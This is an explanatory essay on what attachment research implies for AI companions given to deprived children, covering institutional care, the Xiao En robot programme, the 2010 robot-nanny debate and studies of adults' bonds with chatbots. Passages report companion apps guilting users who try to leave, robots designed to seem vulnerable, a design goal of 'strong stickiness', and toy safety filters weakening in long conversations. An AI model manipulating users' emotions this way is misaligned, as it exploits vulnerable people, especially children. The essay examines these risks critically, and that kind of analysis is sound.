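# What attachment research implies for AI companions given to deprived children

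## Attachment, deprivation and AI companions explained

An AI companion is a conversational AI system made for an ongoing emotional relationship with its user. It may be an app, a toy or a robot. Companies now sell them for young children, and children without a steady, responsive adult have the most obvious use for one. No study appears to have directly tested companions with these children, so it is unknown whether one would help or harm them.

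Suppose a two-year-old girl lives in a children's home where two staff look after fifteen toddlers and shifts change three times a day. A donor sends a talking plush bear with a chatbot inside. When the girl babbles, the bear answers at once, warmly and by name, at any hour, which none of the staff can do. But the bear cannot pick her up or notice that she has a fever. The staff may come to her less often once she cries less, and it is hard to say what she would expect of people after a year of this.

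### Attachment and how researchers measure it

Attachment is a lasting bond in which a child seeks closeness to a particular person for protection and comfort, especially when distressed. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory and set it out most fully in three volumes between 1969 and 1982. He argued that infants inherit a readiness to form this bond, rather than learning it as a by-product of feeding, because infants who stayed close to a protective adult were more likely to survive. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who worked with Bowlby, closely observed mothers and infants and developed a way to compare one bond with another.

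A child uses an attachment figure as a secure base to explore from and a safe haven to return to for comfort. At a playground, for example, a toddler wanders off, glances back, falls over, runs to the parent, calms down and wanders off again. Attachment security is the child's confidence that the figure will be available and responsive. It describes the quality of the bond rather than its strength, so some insecure children cling a great deal and many secure children don't. If a child howls when a toy's battery dies, her distress shows that the toy matters to her, but it is little evidence of whether she is securely attached to it.

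The standard measure is Ainsworth's Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure for infants aged roughly 12 to 18 months. It puts the infant under mild but increasing stress in an unfamiliar room with toys. The first episode takes under a minute and the others about three minutes each, though researchers cut a separation short if the infant becomes very upset.

1. A researcher shows the parent and infant into the room and leaves.
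2. The parent sits by while the infant explores.
3. A stranger comes in, talks with the parent, then approaches the infant.
4. The parent leaves, and the infant stays with the stranger.
5. The parent returns and comforts the infant if necessary, and the stranger leaves.
6. The parent leaves again, and the infant is alone.
7. The stranger returns and tries to comfort the infant.
8. The parent returns, and the stranger leaves.

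Observers give most weight to the two reunions. Secure infants may or may not cry when the parent leaves, but when the parent returns they greet them, take comfort and go back to playing. Avoidant infants ignore the parent or turn away. They look calm, but heart-rate measurements suggest that they are distressed. Resistant infants (also called ambivalent) are clingy and angry at once, and hard to soothe. Mary Main, a colleague of Ainsworth, added disorganised attachment, in which the infant has no coherent way of seeking comfort from the parent. These infants freeze, show fear of the parent, or approach and back away in the same movement.

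The procedure assumes that a short separation is mildly stressful for every infant, but whether it is depends on how families live. In one north German sample of 46 pairs, 52% of infants were classified as avoidant, compared with none in a Japanese sample of 60 pairs. The procedure also assumes that the child has someone to be reunited with. In an institution, researchers have to pick the member of staff who knows the child best, and for some children that choice is close to arbitrary.

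Disorganised attachment describes a child's relationship with one caregiver. It occurs in ordinary families and is not a diagnosis. Psychiatrists recognise two attachment disorders, and both require a history of grossly inadequate care. A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely seeks comfort from anyone and hardly responds when someone offers it. Disinhibited social engagement disorder looks almost like the opposite, because the child is indiscriminately friendly and may climb onto a stranger's lap or walk off with a visitor. Such a child would take eagerly to a bear designed to act friendly towards anyone who speaks to it, and a visitor could mistake that eagerness for recovery.

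### Sensitive periods and effect sizes

A sensitive period is a stage of development in which an experience, or its absence, has stronger and more lasting effects than at other ages. Help that arrives after such a period may achieve less, which makes the question urgent, but the boundaries of these periods are uncertain. Van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on children's institutions for the Lancet journals in *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1*. They found worse development after longer stays but could not separate how long a child had spent in care from the ages at which it happened. For example, a child who enters at birth and leaves at three has had both a long stay and an early one.

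Many of the studies report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If family-raised children average 100 on an intelligence test, institution-raised children average 88, and the standard deviation within each group is 15, the difference is 12/15, or 0.8. This is then multiplied by a correction for small samples, about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of children. The correction lowers the result by about 4% with 20 children and hardly changes it with several hundred. Researchers can use g to compare results from different measures, such as a vocabulary test and a rating of anxiety, but a difference of 0.8 on one may not matter as much to a child as 0.8 on the other.

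### Which children are deprived, and how many

Psychosocial deprivation is a lack of responsive human interaction, even where food and shelter are adequate. It is common in institutional care, where paid staff take shifts looking after groups of children. It also affects foster children who move from home to home before they can settle, children whose parents neglect them, and some children separated from their parents by migration, war or illness.

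Losing a parent is not the same as deprivation. UNICEF counts a child as an orphan after the death of either parent. By that definition there were about 140 million orphans in 2015, but only 15.1 million of them had lost both parents, and most of these lived with relatives. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of the children in so-called orphanages have a living parent. After the tsunami in Aceh, Indonesia, 97.5% of the 16,204 children living in institutions there had been placed by their families. Many children in institutions therefore have a family that might take them back with money or other support, so an AI companion is not the only alternative to institutional care.

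Estimates of the number of children in institutions vary. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues estimate 5.09 to 6.10 million for 2015, based on a systematic review of data from 137 countries. In *Evidence for impact on de-institutionalization*, Bakermans-Kranenburg, Asnin and van IJzendoorn, two of whom worked on that estimate, later put the 2015 figure at about 7.5 million. They take it from a 2020 study by Desmond and others and do not explain how it was calculated. Missing data probably explain the gap. Most countries do not capture these children in household surveys or administrative records, many institutions never register, and there is no standard definition of an institution. Researchers have to estimate the missing numbers statistically, and different methods give different totals. The lower range seems the better one to use because it comes only from the methods with the smallest error.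 However, that error is measured against the countries that do report, and no method can detect unregistered homes.

Definitions matter even more for China's left-behind children, whose parents have moved away for work, usually from a village to a city. *Social Innovation and Health-Related Well-Being of Left-Behind Children* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites official definitions that yield from 9 to 69 million children in 2015. The high figure includes everyone under 18 with at least one migrant parent. The low figure includes only children under 16 who have both parents away, or one parent away and the other unfit as a guardian. Neither figure is a count of deprived children. Many left-behind children live with grandparents who look after them well, and some studies find them no worse off than their neighbours.

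Recent research is thinnest on very young children, the group about whom attachment theory predicts the most. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues found 161 studies published between 2018 and early 2024 on the move from institutions to family care, but only 17 focused on children aged twelve or younger.

### AI companions for children in late 2026

The typical AI toy is a voice chatbot inside a doll or toy animal. A microphone picks up the child's speech, an online AI model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from an American non-profit that reviews media for families, covers three such toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) and warns that some AI toys listen constantly. Older talking dolls played recorded phrases, whereas AI toys hold open-ended conversations. According to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), they also remember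 past interactions and simulate emotional responsiveness. Nearly half of the parents surveyed for that report had bought one or considered it.

China has the widest range on record. Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026) lists plush toys meant to soothe, building-block robots that teach basic coding, and storytellers that make up tales for a particular child. The Shenzhen company Haivivi puts a device in figures of the superhero Ultraman so that they talk like him. Robot pets rely less on speech. Xinhua's *AI "pets" for China's lonely carve out market of their own* (2026) describes Ropet, a furry desktop robot that keeps a constant body temperature and responds to touch and eye contact, and Loona, which moves around the home, follows its owner and greets people at the door. Loona's developer says it has sold more than 100,000, at around 3,000 yuan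 each. Many buyers of robot pets are adults, so sales are a poor measure of how many children have one. Older children can also use companion apps on a phone, which are hardly an option for toddlers.

All these products appeal to a neglected child because they give contingent responses, which promptly follow what the child did and depend on it. Children on an overstretched ward get very few of those. A sensitive response is a contingent response that also fits what the child needs, and the machines are much weaker at this. If a child needs a dry nappy, a kind sentence doesn't help, however promptly it comes. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, two of seven chatbot toys had safety filters that became less reliable as conversations went on. This is a problem for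 AI companions because an ongoing relationship consists of long conversations.

The American market for these toys is contracting. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon has removed toys by Miko, Curio, Ropet and other brands and now requires pre-approval from sellers, while companions marketed to adults remain on sale. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that California will soon ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years. In China, according to Xinhua, shoppers spent 850 million yuan on AI toys online between January and June 2026, nearly three times as much as in the same months of 2025.

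Much of the American worry is that devices will displace human care or relationships. Dana Suskind, a surgeon and professor of paediatrics profiled in NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), expects that many people will use companions as a substitute for the human interaction that children need most. This worry assumes that the child has a family whose attention could be lost. On a ward with two staff for fifteen toddlers, there is less care to displace, but losing the same amount would do a child more harm.

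### Programmes that give companions to deprived children

The best-documented programme is Chinese and predates today's chatbots. From June 2017 to March 2018, the Li Ensan Charity Foundation gave a talking robot, Xiao En, to first- and second-year pupils at three poor rural schools with many left-behind children in Hunan and Sichuan. The robot recited poems, told stories, sang, held private conversations, and passed messages between children and their absent parents. Staff visited each home once a month, and when a child confided suicidal or other risky thoughts to the robot, the project arranged professional counselling.

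Xie and colleagues interviewed the left-behind pupils in spring 2018 and analysed data from 106 of them, with an average age of 7.3. Grandparents looked after 93% of them. The children rated their own physical, emotional, social and school functioning on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Those who used a robot scored 20 points higher overall than those who did not, after adjusting for family circumstances.

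That huge difference rests on only four pupils, who had no robot because the supply ran out before their turn. The rest of the analysis compares heavier users with lighter ones. There, the link with emotional functioning was weak, at 2.9 points for each further hour of daily use, with a standard error of 2.2, which chance could easily produce. The clearest link was with physical functioning, which covers such things as finding sport difficult. A talking robot seems unlikely to make a child better at sport, but a healthy, lively child might play with a robot more, and Xie and colleagues warn that causation may run in that direction.

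Even the amount of use is doubtful. The study gives an average of 1.3 hours a day, yet nearly three-quarters of the children reported less than one hour. Scoring the four answer categories (none, under one hour, one to two, over two) as 0, 1, 2 and 3 also produces an average of 1.3, so the figure may well be a mean of category codes rather than hours. *Intelligent Robots and Rural Children* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier evaluation of the same robots, also gives 1.3 hours a day, for 156 rural children, and reports strong positive effects on child development.

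The messaging function deserves more attention than the averages because it was the only part of the robot that connected the child to an actual parent. About 71% of children used it, compared with more than 90% for every other function. Many messages never arrived because the internet connection was poor or the parent was unavailable. Neither use of the function nor satisfaction with it was associated with higher scores. The programme therefore never fairly tested the design that would have relied most on human attachment.

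None of this tests attachment. The children were about seven, most had a grandparent at home, and the questionnaire had no question about who they turned to when frightened. It is unclear whether anyone has studied the effects of giving AI companions to refugee children or to toddlers in institutions.

Hangzhou's children's welfare institution uses AI for another purpose, as 陈, 温 and 倪 (2026) report in *暖心 AI日夜守护“星星的孩子” 智能系统落地儿福院 让康复服务更精准*. Its system tracks the children's movements, vital signs and sleep and sends alerts to the responsible carer's smartwatch, but does not talk to the children. One child had fallen during the day and told nobody. At 12:46 that night the system flagged restless sleep, and staff found a head injury and took the child to the infirmary. The account comes from the supplier, so it is also an advertisement. Still, the system it describes brings an adult to the child,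 which an AI companion does only if designed to.

A Chinese project with companion robots for older people gives an idea of what a serious study would involve. It plans to place free devices in 300 to 500 households and follow the households for three years, according to *和机器人做三年“室友”* (张 and 陈, 2026). Participants sign a consent form and may withdraw at any time. A two-year-old can do neither, and the guardian who would consent for a child in an institution may be the institution's director.

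### Four possible benefits

Claims about companions for deprived children tend to run together four benefits that need different evidence.

Momentary comfort is the most modest benefit. The girl on the ward wakes, cries, hears the bear and settles. An observer can measure how many minutes this takes, and an ordinary blanket may work just as well. Comfort has value even if it leads to nothing else, but it can also hide a need. If a soothing toy had lulled the Hangzhou child back to sleep, the staff might not have found the injury until morning.

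If a companion stimulated a child's language and thought, the child's vocabulary or test scores would improve over months. This does not require a bond, since children learn words from people they hardly know. Despite her warnings, Suskind accepts that an interactive AI tutor might help some children learn. Such gains would not show that the child felt any safer, but they would be worth having, because cognitive delays are among the largest that van IJzendoorn and colleagues associate with institutional care.

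A child's fondness for a toy does not establish a secure attachment to it, which is a much stronger claim. One would have to see a frightened child go to the companion in preference to other things, calm down there and return to play, and do so because past experience has taught the child to expect help. It would also matter whether the companion made it easier or harder for the child to form such a bond with a person.

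People who speak of rescuing deprived children usually hope the children will later have normal relationships, which includes making friends, trusting a foster parent, and keeping a sensible distance from strangers. These outcomes take years to observe, so a manufacturer's film of children smiling at a toy bear is evidence only about the first few minutes. Even a secure attachment in infancy doesn't guarantee normal later relationships, since early attachment patterns do not reliably last into adulthood. An AI companion could conceivably help a withdrawn child form relationships by giving them practice in conversation, without becoming an attachment figure. It could also damage the child's later relationships, even if it provided comfort and improved their vocabulary, if the child came to expect that others never tire and never want anything in return.

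## What attachment theory requires of a caregiver, and whether a machine could meet it

*The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) argued against leaving young children in the care of robots, and a number of roboticists and psychologists wrote replies. One reply, *Strange Carers*, by Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, lists what distinguishes an attachment figure from a friend or a favourite toy. Waters had written a book on the Strange Situation with Ainsworth, so the list stays close to the original theory.

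1. The child prefers this figure to others, especially when unsure or in danger.
2. The figure is familiar, so the child has learned what to expect.
3. The figure is relatively unique. A child may have several attachment figures, but far fewer than friends or acquaintances.
4. The figure has an identity. The child knows it as an individual, and another won't quite do.
5. The child uses the figure as a secure base and a safe haven.
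6. The child grieves at losing the figure.

Petters and colleagues imagined a part-time robot carer whose role relative to the parent is roughly that of a nurse to a doctor. The parent oversees the child's care, while the robot carries out particular tasks and hands control back when necessary. They thought a child could become familiar with such a robot, prefer it in some situations, and perhaps retreat to it when distressed, if only to make it call the parent. They found it less plausible that the relationship would involve uniqueness, identity, complex use of the robot as a secure base, or mourning.

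### A talking bear against the six criteria

A present-day AI companion can easily become familiar to a child. If the bear answers whenever the girl on the ward babbles, she will know within weeks what to expect of it. The bear needs no memory for this, because she is the one learning what to expect. Its memory starts to matter once she is old enough to tell it about her day and to notice the next morning that it has no record of what she said.

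Preference is harder to establish. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a 2007 study in which Tanaka and others placed QRIO, a small humanoid robot, in a day-care centre for five months. Children aged 10 to 24 months hugged the robot, looked after it, and touched it more than they touched a teddy bear or a toy robot that didn't move. In other studies, children said they would like the company of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, when they were sad. But none of these studies had a frightened child choose between a robot and a familiar adult, which is the situation that matters most. A child on the ward at night who turns to the bear because nobody else comes has not shown a preference for it.

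A toy doesn't need AI to have an identity. Many toddlers will accept only their own battered toy rabbit and refuse any other of the same make. A chatbot toy's identity is less stable because the manufacturer can replace the model overnight while the body stays the same. Relative uniqueness also depends on how many other attachment figures the child has, and some children in institutions may have none.

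Petters and colleagues break the secure base down into tasks. The adult guides the child's attention, explains things, shows caution or reassurance, clears away dangers, helps with problems so that the child keeps exploring, and listens to the child's own explanations and improves them. A chatbot can now do the spoken parts if the child can follow it, which a two-year-old mostly can't. Showing caution takes more than talk. In experiments that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, ten-month-olds crawled over what looked like a sheer drop if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. The mother has to see the drop and where the infant is heading, and judge whether it is safe to continue. A toy bear with a microphone but no camera can't do any of this.

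Later events have weakened the doubts about grief raised in 2010. Moxie was a small talking robot for children, made by an American company called Embodied. In December 2024, the company told customers that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie needed the company's online service to converse. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why the robot would no longer speak to them.

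Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched social media for such videos and found 11 directly about the shutdown. They chose four that showed distress and edited them into a film for a survey of adults. The videos show that some children were very upset, though a small child may also sob over something as minor as a burst balloon. We can't tell from them how many of the children in tens of thousands of families were upset, or whether they still were a month later.

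Calling all of these bonds attachments hides how much they differ. In *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rabb, Law and colleagues complain that robotics researchers often use the word to mean little more than accumulated good experiences with an object. They propose a spectrum from weak to strong, depending on how far a person seeks closeness to the robot, finds comfort in it, explores from it and is distressed by separation. A well-cared-for child's bond with today's toys is probably near the weak end, but a deprived child might bond more strongly. Rabb and colleagues cite experiments in which reminding people how unreliable others can be raised their scores on a measure of attachment to objects.

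### Being attached and being secure

Petters and colleagues distinguish forming a bond from being secure in it, and a machine could go wrong in either respect. In their account, security includes confidence that the attachment figure is competent.

The danger is that a robot may be the wrong first bond for a child. But the psychiatrist Michael Rutter concluded from clinical research that children who had no chance to form an attachment, usually because of illness, institutional care or repeated changes of foster home, were at greater risk of later psychiatric problems. Petters and colleagues thought that nobody knew enough about bonding to say whether a bond with a robot is better than none, or whether a child could build later social learning on it, and this still seems to be true.

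The risk to the girl's security comes from what she learns to expect. The bear always answers her, but when she has a fever, its answers leave her hot and thirsty. She may learn that the bear is available and responsive but not competent. If the battery runs down every other evening, she can't count on an answer either.

Expectations can differ from one relationship to another, and later experience can change them. So the girl will not necessarily expect people to fail her if the bear does, which is reassuring, but a reliable bear will not necessarily lead her to trust people either.

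Petters and colleagues thought that the quality of the parents' care would ultimately matter more than the quality of the robot's. They argued that an older child would notice if selfish parents used a robot to keep her out of the way, and that knowing this would shape her character more than anything the robot did. This is convincing for a child with parents at home, but the quality of the robot's care would matter much more for a child with no steady carer.

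### The 2010 dispute over robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey based their case on the difference between contingent and sensitive responses. They accepted that robots could respond promptly to touch, speech and facial expressions, and that children would enjoy it. But a good carer responds to the cause of an emotion as well as its display. A child who is crying because she has lost a toy needs something different from a child who is crying because someone has abused her, even if their faces look the same. Sharkey and Sharkey quoted a passage from Ainsworth in which mothers of insecure infants try to socialise with a hungry baby and play with a tired one, and they expected robots to make this kind of mistake constantly.

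They concluded that a child left almost exclusively in a robot's care would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder. They were thinking mainly of children up to the age of five, and thought that a couple of hours a day with a robot was probably no worse than television. They had no direct evidence, and pointed out that an experiment on long-term robot care would be unethical.

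Their step from insensitive care to insecure attachment is weaker than it looks, because a meta-analysis of more than 65 studies, cited in *Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory*, found only a modest association between the two. The problem with the step to attachment disorder is that the absence of people might explain the whole disorder. These disorders follow grossly inadequate care, and a child whom only a robot looks after is by definition getting almost no human care. The argument is therefore a good reason not to take a child away from people and give her to a robot, but we can't infer from it whether a robot would help or harm a child whom people have already left alone.

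Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with much of this but thought the extreme case unlikely. No company wants to be liable for harm to children, so manufacturers would sell their robots as toys or monitors and play down what they could do. Parents would discover that a robot keeps a child busy, as they had with television, and would mostly use it to supplement their own care. Bryson thought robots might change how much attention an adult could give to other things, or how many children one adult could manage. In a family this may mean a calmer parent, but a children's home could take it as a reason to employ fewer staff.

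Bryson also worried that, because robots are more predictable than people, some children might come to prefer them, bond less with their parents and friends, and keep that preference for life. But Bryson allowed that this predictability might comfort a child and strengthen their sense of self-worth.

The forecast about marketing was only partly right. Manufacturers do sell these products as toys, but not all of their marketing undersells them. Yang and colleagues report that marketing for children's companion robots promises support at any hour, with phrases such as "always patient, always present".

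In their response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) said they had deliberately chosen the extreme case. They wanted to examine robot care the way engineers test a system, by pushing it until it breaks and then working backwards to find where the trouble began. They accepted Bryson's point that robots would probably enter homes by stealth rather than through false advertising. They compared the likely disclaimers to a sign in a San Francisco shop that said its marijuana pipes were for tobacco only. They argued against Petters and colleagues that a robot assistant would take on more of the childminding with each upgrade.

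The commentators disagreed about how a child's age affects the risk. Movellan, a roboticist, thought that children over 12 months would be safe because their main attachments would already have formed. Ruiz-del-Solar set the threshold at five years. Wallach doubted that a robot rocking a baby to sleep was worse than leaving the baby alone in a crib, and was more worried about older children. Petters and colleagues also expected caregiving to get harder as the child grew. Movellan's argument fails for many children in institutions, who may reach three or four without having formed a main attachment.

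Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, objected that the Sharkeys had presented a slippery slope without showing that each step was likely. Even a series of likely steps can end early. If each falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking over the next, the expected number of fallen trees is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, and the chance of a fall spreading to twenty more is 0.9 to the power of 20, about 12%. Most parents want to be with their children and companies want to avoid lawsuits, so the slide to near-exclusive robot care would probably stop early.

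This is a good reply for ordinary families. But a toddler on a ward with two staff for fifteen children already gets little human care, and has no parent there to stop it from declining further. Prescott also argued, about robots for the elderly, that voters would punish a government that left old people to machines. That argument applies less well to toddlers, who can't vote.

### The argument that a machine is better than nothing

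Sharkey and Sharkey conceded that robots might be better than nothing in places as bad as the Romanian orphanages of the 1980s, but only as a last resort. They drew partly on experiments in which infant monkeys clung to cloth mothers for comfort but still developed abnormally. The case for giving AI companions to deprived children can be set out in five premises, each testable with a different kind of evidence.

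1. Children with very little human contact suffer serious and lasting harm. Researchers have tested this by comparing children who left institutions at different ages.
2. Some of the harm comes from a lack of prompt, warm responses, which a machine can supply. Experiments on animals raised with artificial mothers bear on this, as does laboratory work that compares people, screens and machines.
3. Real children would benefit from a companion in practice. The evidence comes from trials of comfort toys, robots and chatbots, and from studies of children who already use AI companions.
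4. The companion would not reduce the human contact that the child still has. Measurements of how devices change adults' behaviour around children test this.
5. Nobody can provide more human care instead. Trials of foster care and of better institutional care show what the alternatives achieve.

The conclusion is that the child should have a companion, but without the last premise, the others show only that the companion would improve on the child's present situation. If the director of a children's home can afford either fifteen talking bears or another carer for some months, showing that the bears are better than nothing isn't enough to justify buying them.

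The Sharkeys worried that people would use the argument wherever money was short and children needed more staff and better regulation. Accepting the argument could also help keep its last premise, that there is no alternative, true. Once every cot has a bear, the director has a weaker case for another carer and the ministry can more easily refuse to fund one, so the children still have no alternative the next year. This doesn't make the argument invalid, and a child who is alone tonight gains nothing from a carer nobody will hire. But it is a reason to ask who is making the argument and whether they control the staffing budget.

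The Sharkeys had no such objection to robots that a parent operates remotely, for example to talk to and hug a child in quarantine. These robots connect the child to a person, as Xiao En's messaging function was meant to do.

Prescott draws a parallel with nurseries, which people in the 1970s feared would damage children by separating them from their mothers. Researchers later recognised that good nursery care can benefit children from disadvantaged or stressful homes. The parallel shows that the effect of extra care depends on what the child would otherwise have. But nurseries help children by giving them more time with people, so their success doesn't show that a machine can provide the care.

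### What has changed since 2010

The childcare robots that Sharkey and Sharkey reviewed could barely talk. NEC's PaPeRo, one of the most advanced, could say that it liked gentle people if a child asked the right question, and told jokes or danced when it got stuck. The Sharkeys expected superficially convincing conversation within five to ten years. AI toys now hold open-ended conversations, so the premise that these machines can barely talk is out of date. The assumption that a machine couldn't reason about why a child is upset is also partly out of date. A current language model given a good description of a crying child can suggest a dozen causes and ask sensible questions about them. It is much more limited by what it can observe and what it can do next.

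Machines have become good at explanation and discussion, but no toy on the market can change a nappy. An AI companion is therefore now least suited to infants, whom attachment research is most concerned about. Petters and colleagues had thought that robots might manage the basic care of infants, but that the skills an older child needs from an attachment figure would be almost impossibly abstract to program.

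Infants also need to be held. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, distinguish needs that a robot can meet by performing a function, such as singing a lullaby, from those that seem to require a living body. They put touch, smell and eye contact in the second group. Their case is stronger for touch than for smell, for which they mainly argue that smells stir strong emotions. They add that a child used to a robot's even temper might find human emotions frightening and withdraw. However, they also say a neutral robot would be preferable to a violent adult. They think the acceptability of a childcare robot depends on the type of care, the context, and how much of the child's care it takes over.

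Continuity is no easier to guarantee than it was in 2010, and may be harder now that the toy's conversation depends on a company's servers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that vulnerability to a product's withdrawal is a harmful trait, though it describes its account of causes and effects as speculative. When Moxie shut down, Embodied offered software that could keep the robots running. Yang and colleagues call this damage control, because it came at the last minute, required technical skill and had little support. In a children's home with no technician, the robots would have stopped working, and children who had already lost one carer after another would have lost a companion too.

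It is also unsettled who is responsible for harm. Sharkey and Sharkey foresaw a chain of responsibility that ran from the carer through the manufacturer to the programmers and researchers. Yang and colleagues showed their film to 72 American adults and asked who was to blame for the children's suffering. They named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether a service like this should have to continue after a company closes. The survey measured opinion, not legal duty, but it suggests that there is no obvious person to hold responsible, whereas an inspector can at least question or dismiss a human carer who ignores a fever.

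### Whether adults' bonds with chatbots are attachments

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people form attachments to AI companions because their behaviour shows all four standard markers of attachment: they keep the companion close, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base for other activities. In a survey he cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a beloved pet. After Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and users more often wrote that their companion's personality was gone.

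The evidence for comfort is also fairly good, since several trials have found short-term relief from loneliness. De Freitas admits that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. It includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one, and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers had used companions to practise social interaction. But practising conversation is different from having a secure base, which means exploring with more confidence because someone is there to support you.

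De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other attachment targets have only in part. They respond, seem to empathise and to have an inner life, validate the user's feelings, are always available, don't judge, and can appear to need care. People aren't always available and they do judge, so by this list a chatbot has more of the relevant features than a mother does. The list omits the ability to protect, which an adult who wants to feel heard may not miss. But in Bowlby's theory, protection is the whole reason an infant stays close to a caregiver.

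A more original part of the theory concerns the urge to give care. Attachment leads people to seek comfort, and a separate caregiving system leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. De Freitas argues that apps exploit this system, for instance by appealing to users' guilt when they try to leave. For the user, leaving then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

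De Freitas draws two predictions from this. If an experiment strengthens a user's attachment, the companion's displays of distress should be more effective at keeping the user from leaving. Feeling responsible for the companion should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers allow for how much comfort those users seek from it.

The toddlers who looked after QRIO suggest that small children can feel this urge too. Rabb and colleagues note that some designers make robots seem vulnerable so that people will accept them. A deprived child could end up looking after the bear even though she lacks a caregiver herself.

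Almost all of this evidence comes from adults and teenagers, and the studies of closeness and mourning mostly recruited people who had chosen a companion app and kept using it. These people had learned what relationships are like from other people long before they used a chatbot. The findings therefore show that someone who already knows how to form attachments can form one to a machine, but not whether a two-year-old could form a first attachment to one. The definition of attachment is also disputed. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars think research on AI has drifted from the classic definition and should return to it.

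### A robot trained on attachment theory

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, tried to build the theory into a product, a dinosaur-shaped robot with a camera, a touch sensor and a language model. They recorded 128 children aged 2 to 10 with their caregivers and cut the recordings into 125,382 clips. Annotators rated possible responses from 1 to 7 for how preferable they were and from 0 to 4 for risk. The team then trained the model to favour responses with a high value of

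*p* − λ(1 + *u*)*r*,

where *p* is the preference score, *r* the risk score, λ the basic weight on risk, and *u* the model's uncertainty. Suppose λ is 0.45, the starting value, and the model has two possible replies. A playful one scores 6 for preference and 2 for risk, and a plainer one scores 5 and 0. If the model is certain, the playful reply is worth 6 − 0.45 × 2 = 5.1 and beats the plain one at 5. If *u* rises to 1, the weight on risk doubles, the playful reply falls to 4.2 and the plain one wins. So the robot becomes more cautious when the model is unsure about a child, which is a sensible design.

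Wang and colleagues tested the model on a benchmark of ten skills, such as recognising emotions, comforting, encouraging exploration and remembering earlier sessions. It averaged 57.15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models they tried, averaged 53.43%, and human experts averaged 72.3% on a sample of the tasks. The model scored only 45.79% on memory. It scored 72.99% on secure-base behaviour, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to the experts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.30% without special training. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

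This benchmark cannot show that a child is secure with the robot, because it rates a model's replies to clips of children, most of whom will never depend on that model. Security is a child's expectation that her caregiver will help her, formed over months of being frightened, hungry or hurt and seeing how the caregiver responds. To measure it, researchers would have to watch how a frightened child behaves with a robot she has lived with for some time.

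The paper's average score can mislead. It rose to 60.42% when the team removed the penalty for risk, even though the model's ability to detect risk collapsed. At the setting the team recommends, a safety filter replaces 9% of replies with a refusal. A refusal may be the safest reply, but a distressed child could feel turned away. In its design notes, the team also aims for "strong stickiness", meaning that children should keep coming back, whereas a securely attached child can go for long stretches without seeking out the attachment figure.

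### One attachment figure or several

A machine that becomes a child's main attachment figure keeps a person out of that role if she can have only one, but it might be an addition if she can have several. Bowlby often described attachment as monotropic, meaning that it tends to focus on one or very few people. Family courts took up a separate idea, that each child has one "psychological parent" who should take priority over everyone else.

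Most attachment researchers no longer hold the strict version. In *Attachment Goes to Court*, a consensus statement by seventy of them, Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues (2021) set out three basic principles: children need familiar, non-abusive caregivers, continuous good-enough care is valuable, and children benefit from a network of attachment relationships. They suggest that early studies made attachment theory seem to support the idea of one psychological parent because they usually examined only the parent who stayed at home, in most cases the mother.

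Research outside Western families supports the same conclusion. Becke and Bongard (2018), in *Comparing Attachment Networks During Middle Childhood in Two Contrasting Cultural Contexts*, studied whom children in Cameroon and Germany were attached to. They criticise earlier work for looking only at parents and so missing other people who make children feel secure, including in Western settings. *Attachment Theory*, a paper on Indigenous children in child protection, argues that where relatives and neighbours share the care, a child can find a secure base in the whole group. These findings don't overturn the core of the theory, since *Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory* reports that studies in Africa, China, Israel, Japan and Indonesia found similar patterns of attachment behaviour, and that most infants were secure.

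It is less clear how the relationships combine. *A Critical Exploration of Child-Parent Attachment as a Contextual Construct* describes a proposal that people rank them, giving more weight to those in which they have spent more time or invested more emotion. *Children's Representations of Attachment and Positive Teacher–Child Relationships* notes that very few studies can show how much each one contributes. If time counts for a lot, the situation on the ward is worrying, because a bear in the cot every night would be with the girl for far longer than any one member of staff, and might rank highest even if it were a poor caregiver.

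On balance, the evidence that children can have several attachment figures makes it less likely that a bond with a machine would prevent a later bond with a foster parent. It doesn't show that a machine can be one of those figures, since every figure in these studies was a person who could pick the child up. The evidence also comes mostly from children who already had at least one such person. Researchers have barely begun to study what happens when a machine is added to a child's attachment figures, let alone when the child has only the machine. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* reviewed publications on children and AI from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 5.26% looked at how AI affects the way relationships and attachments form.

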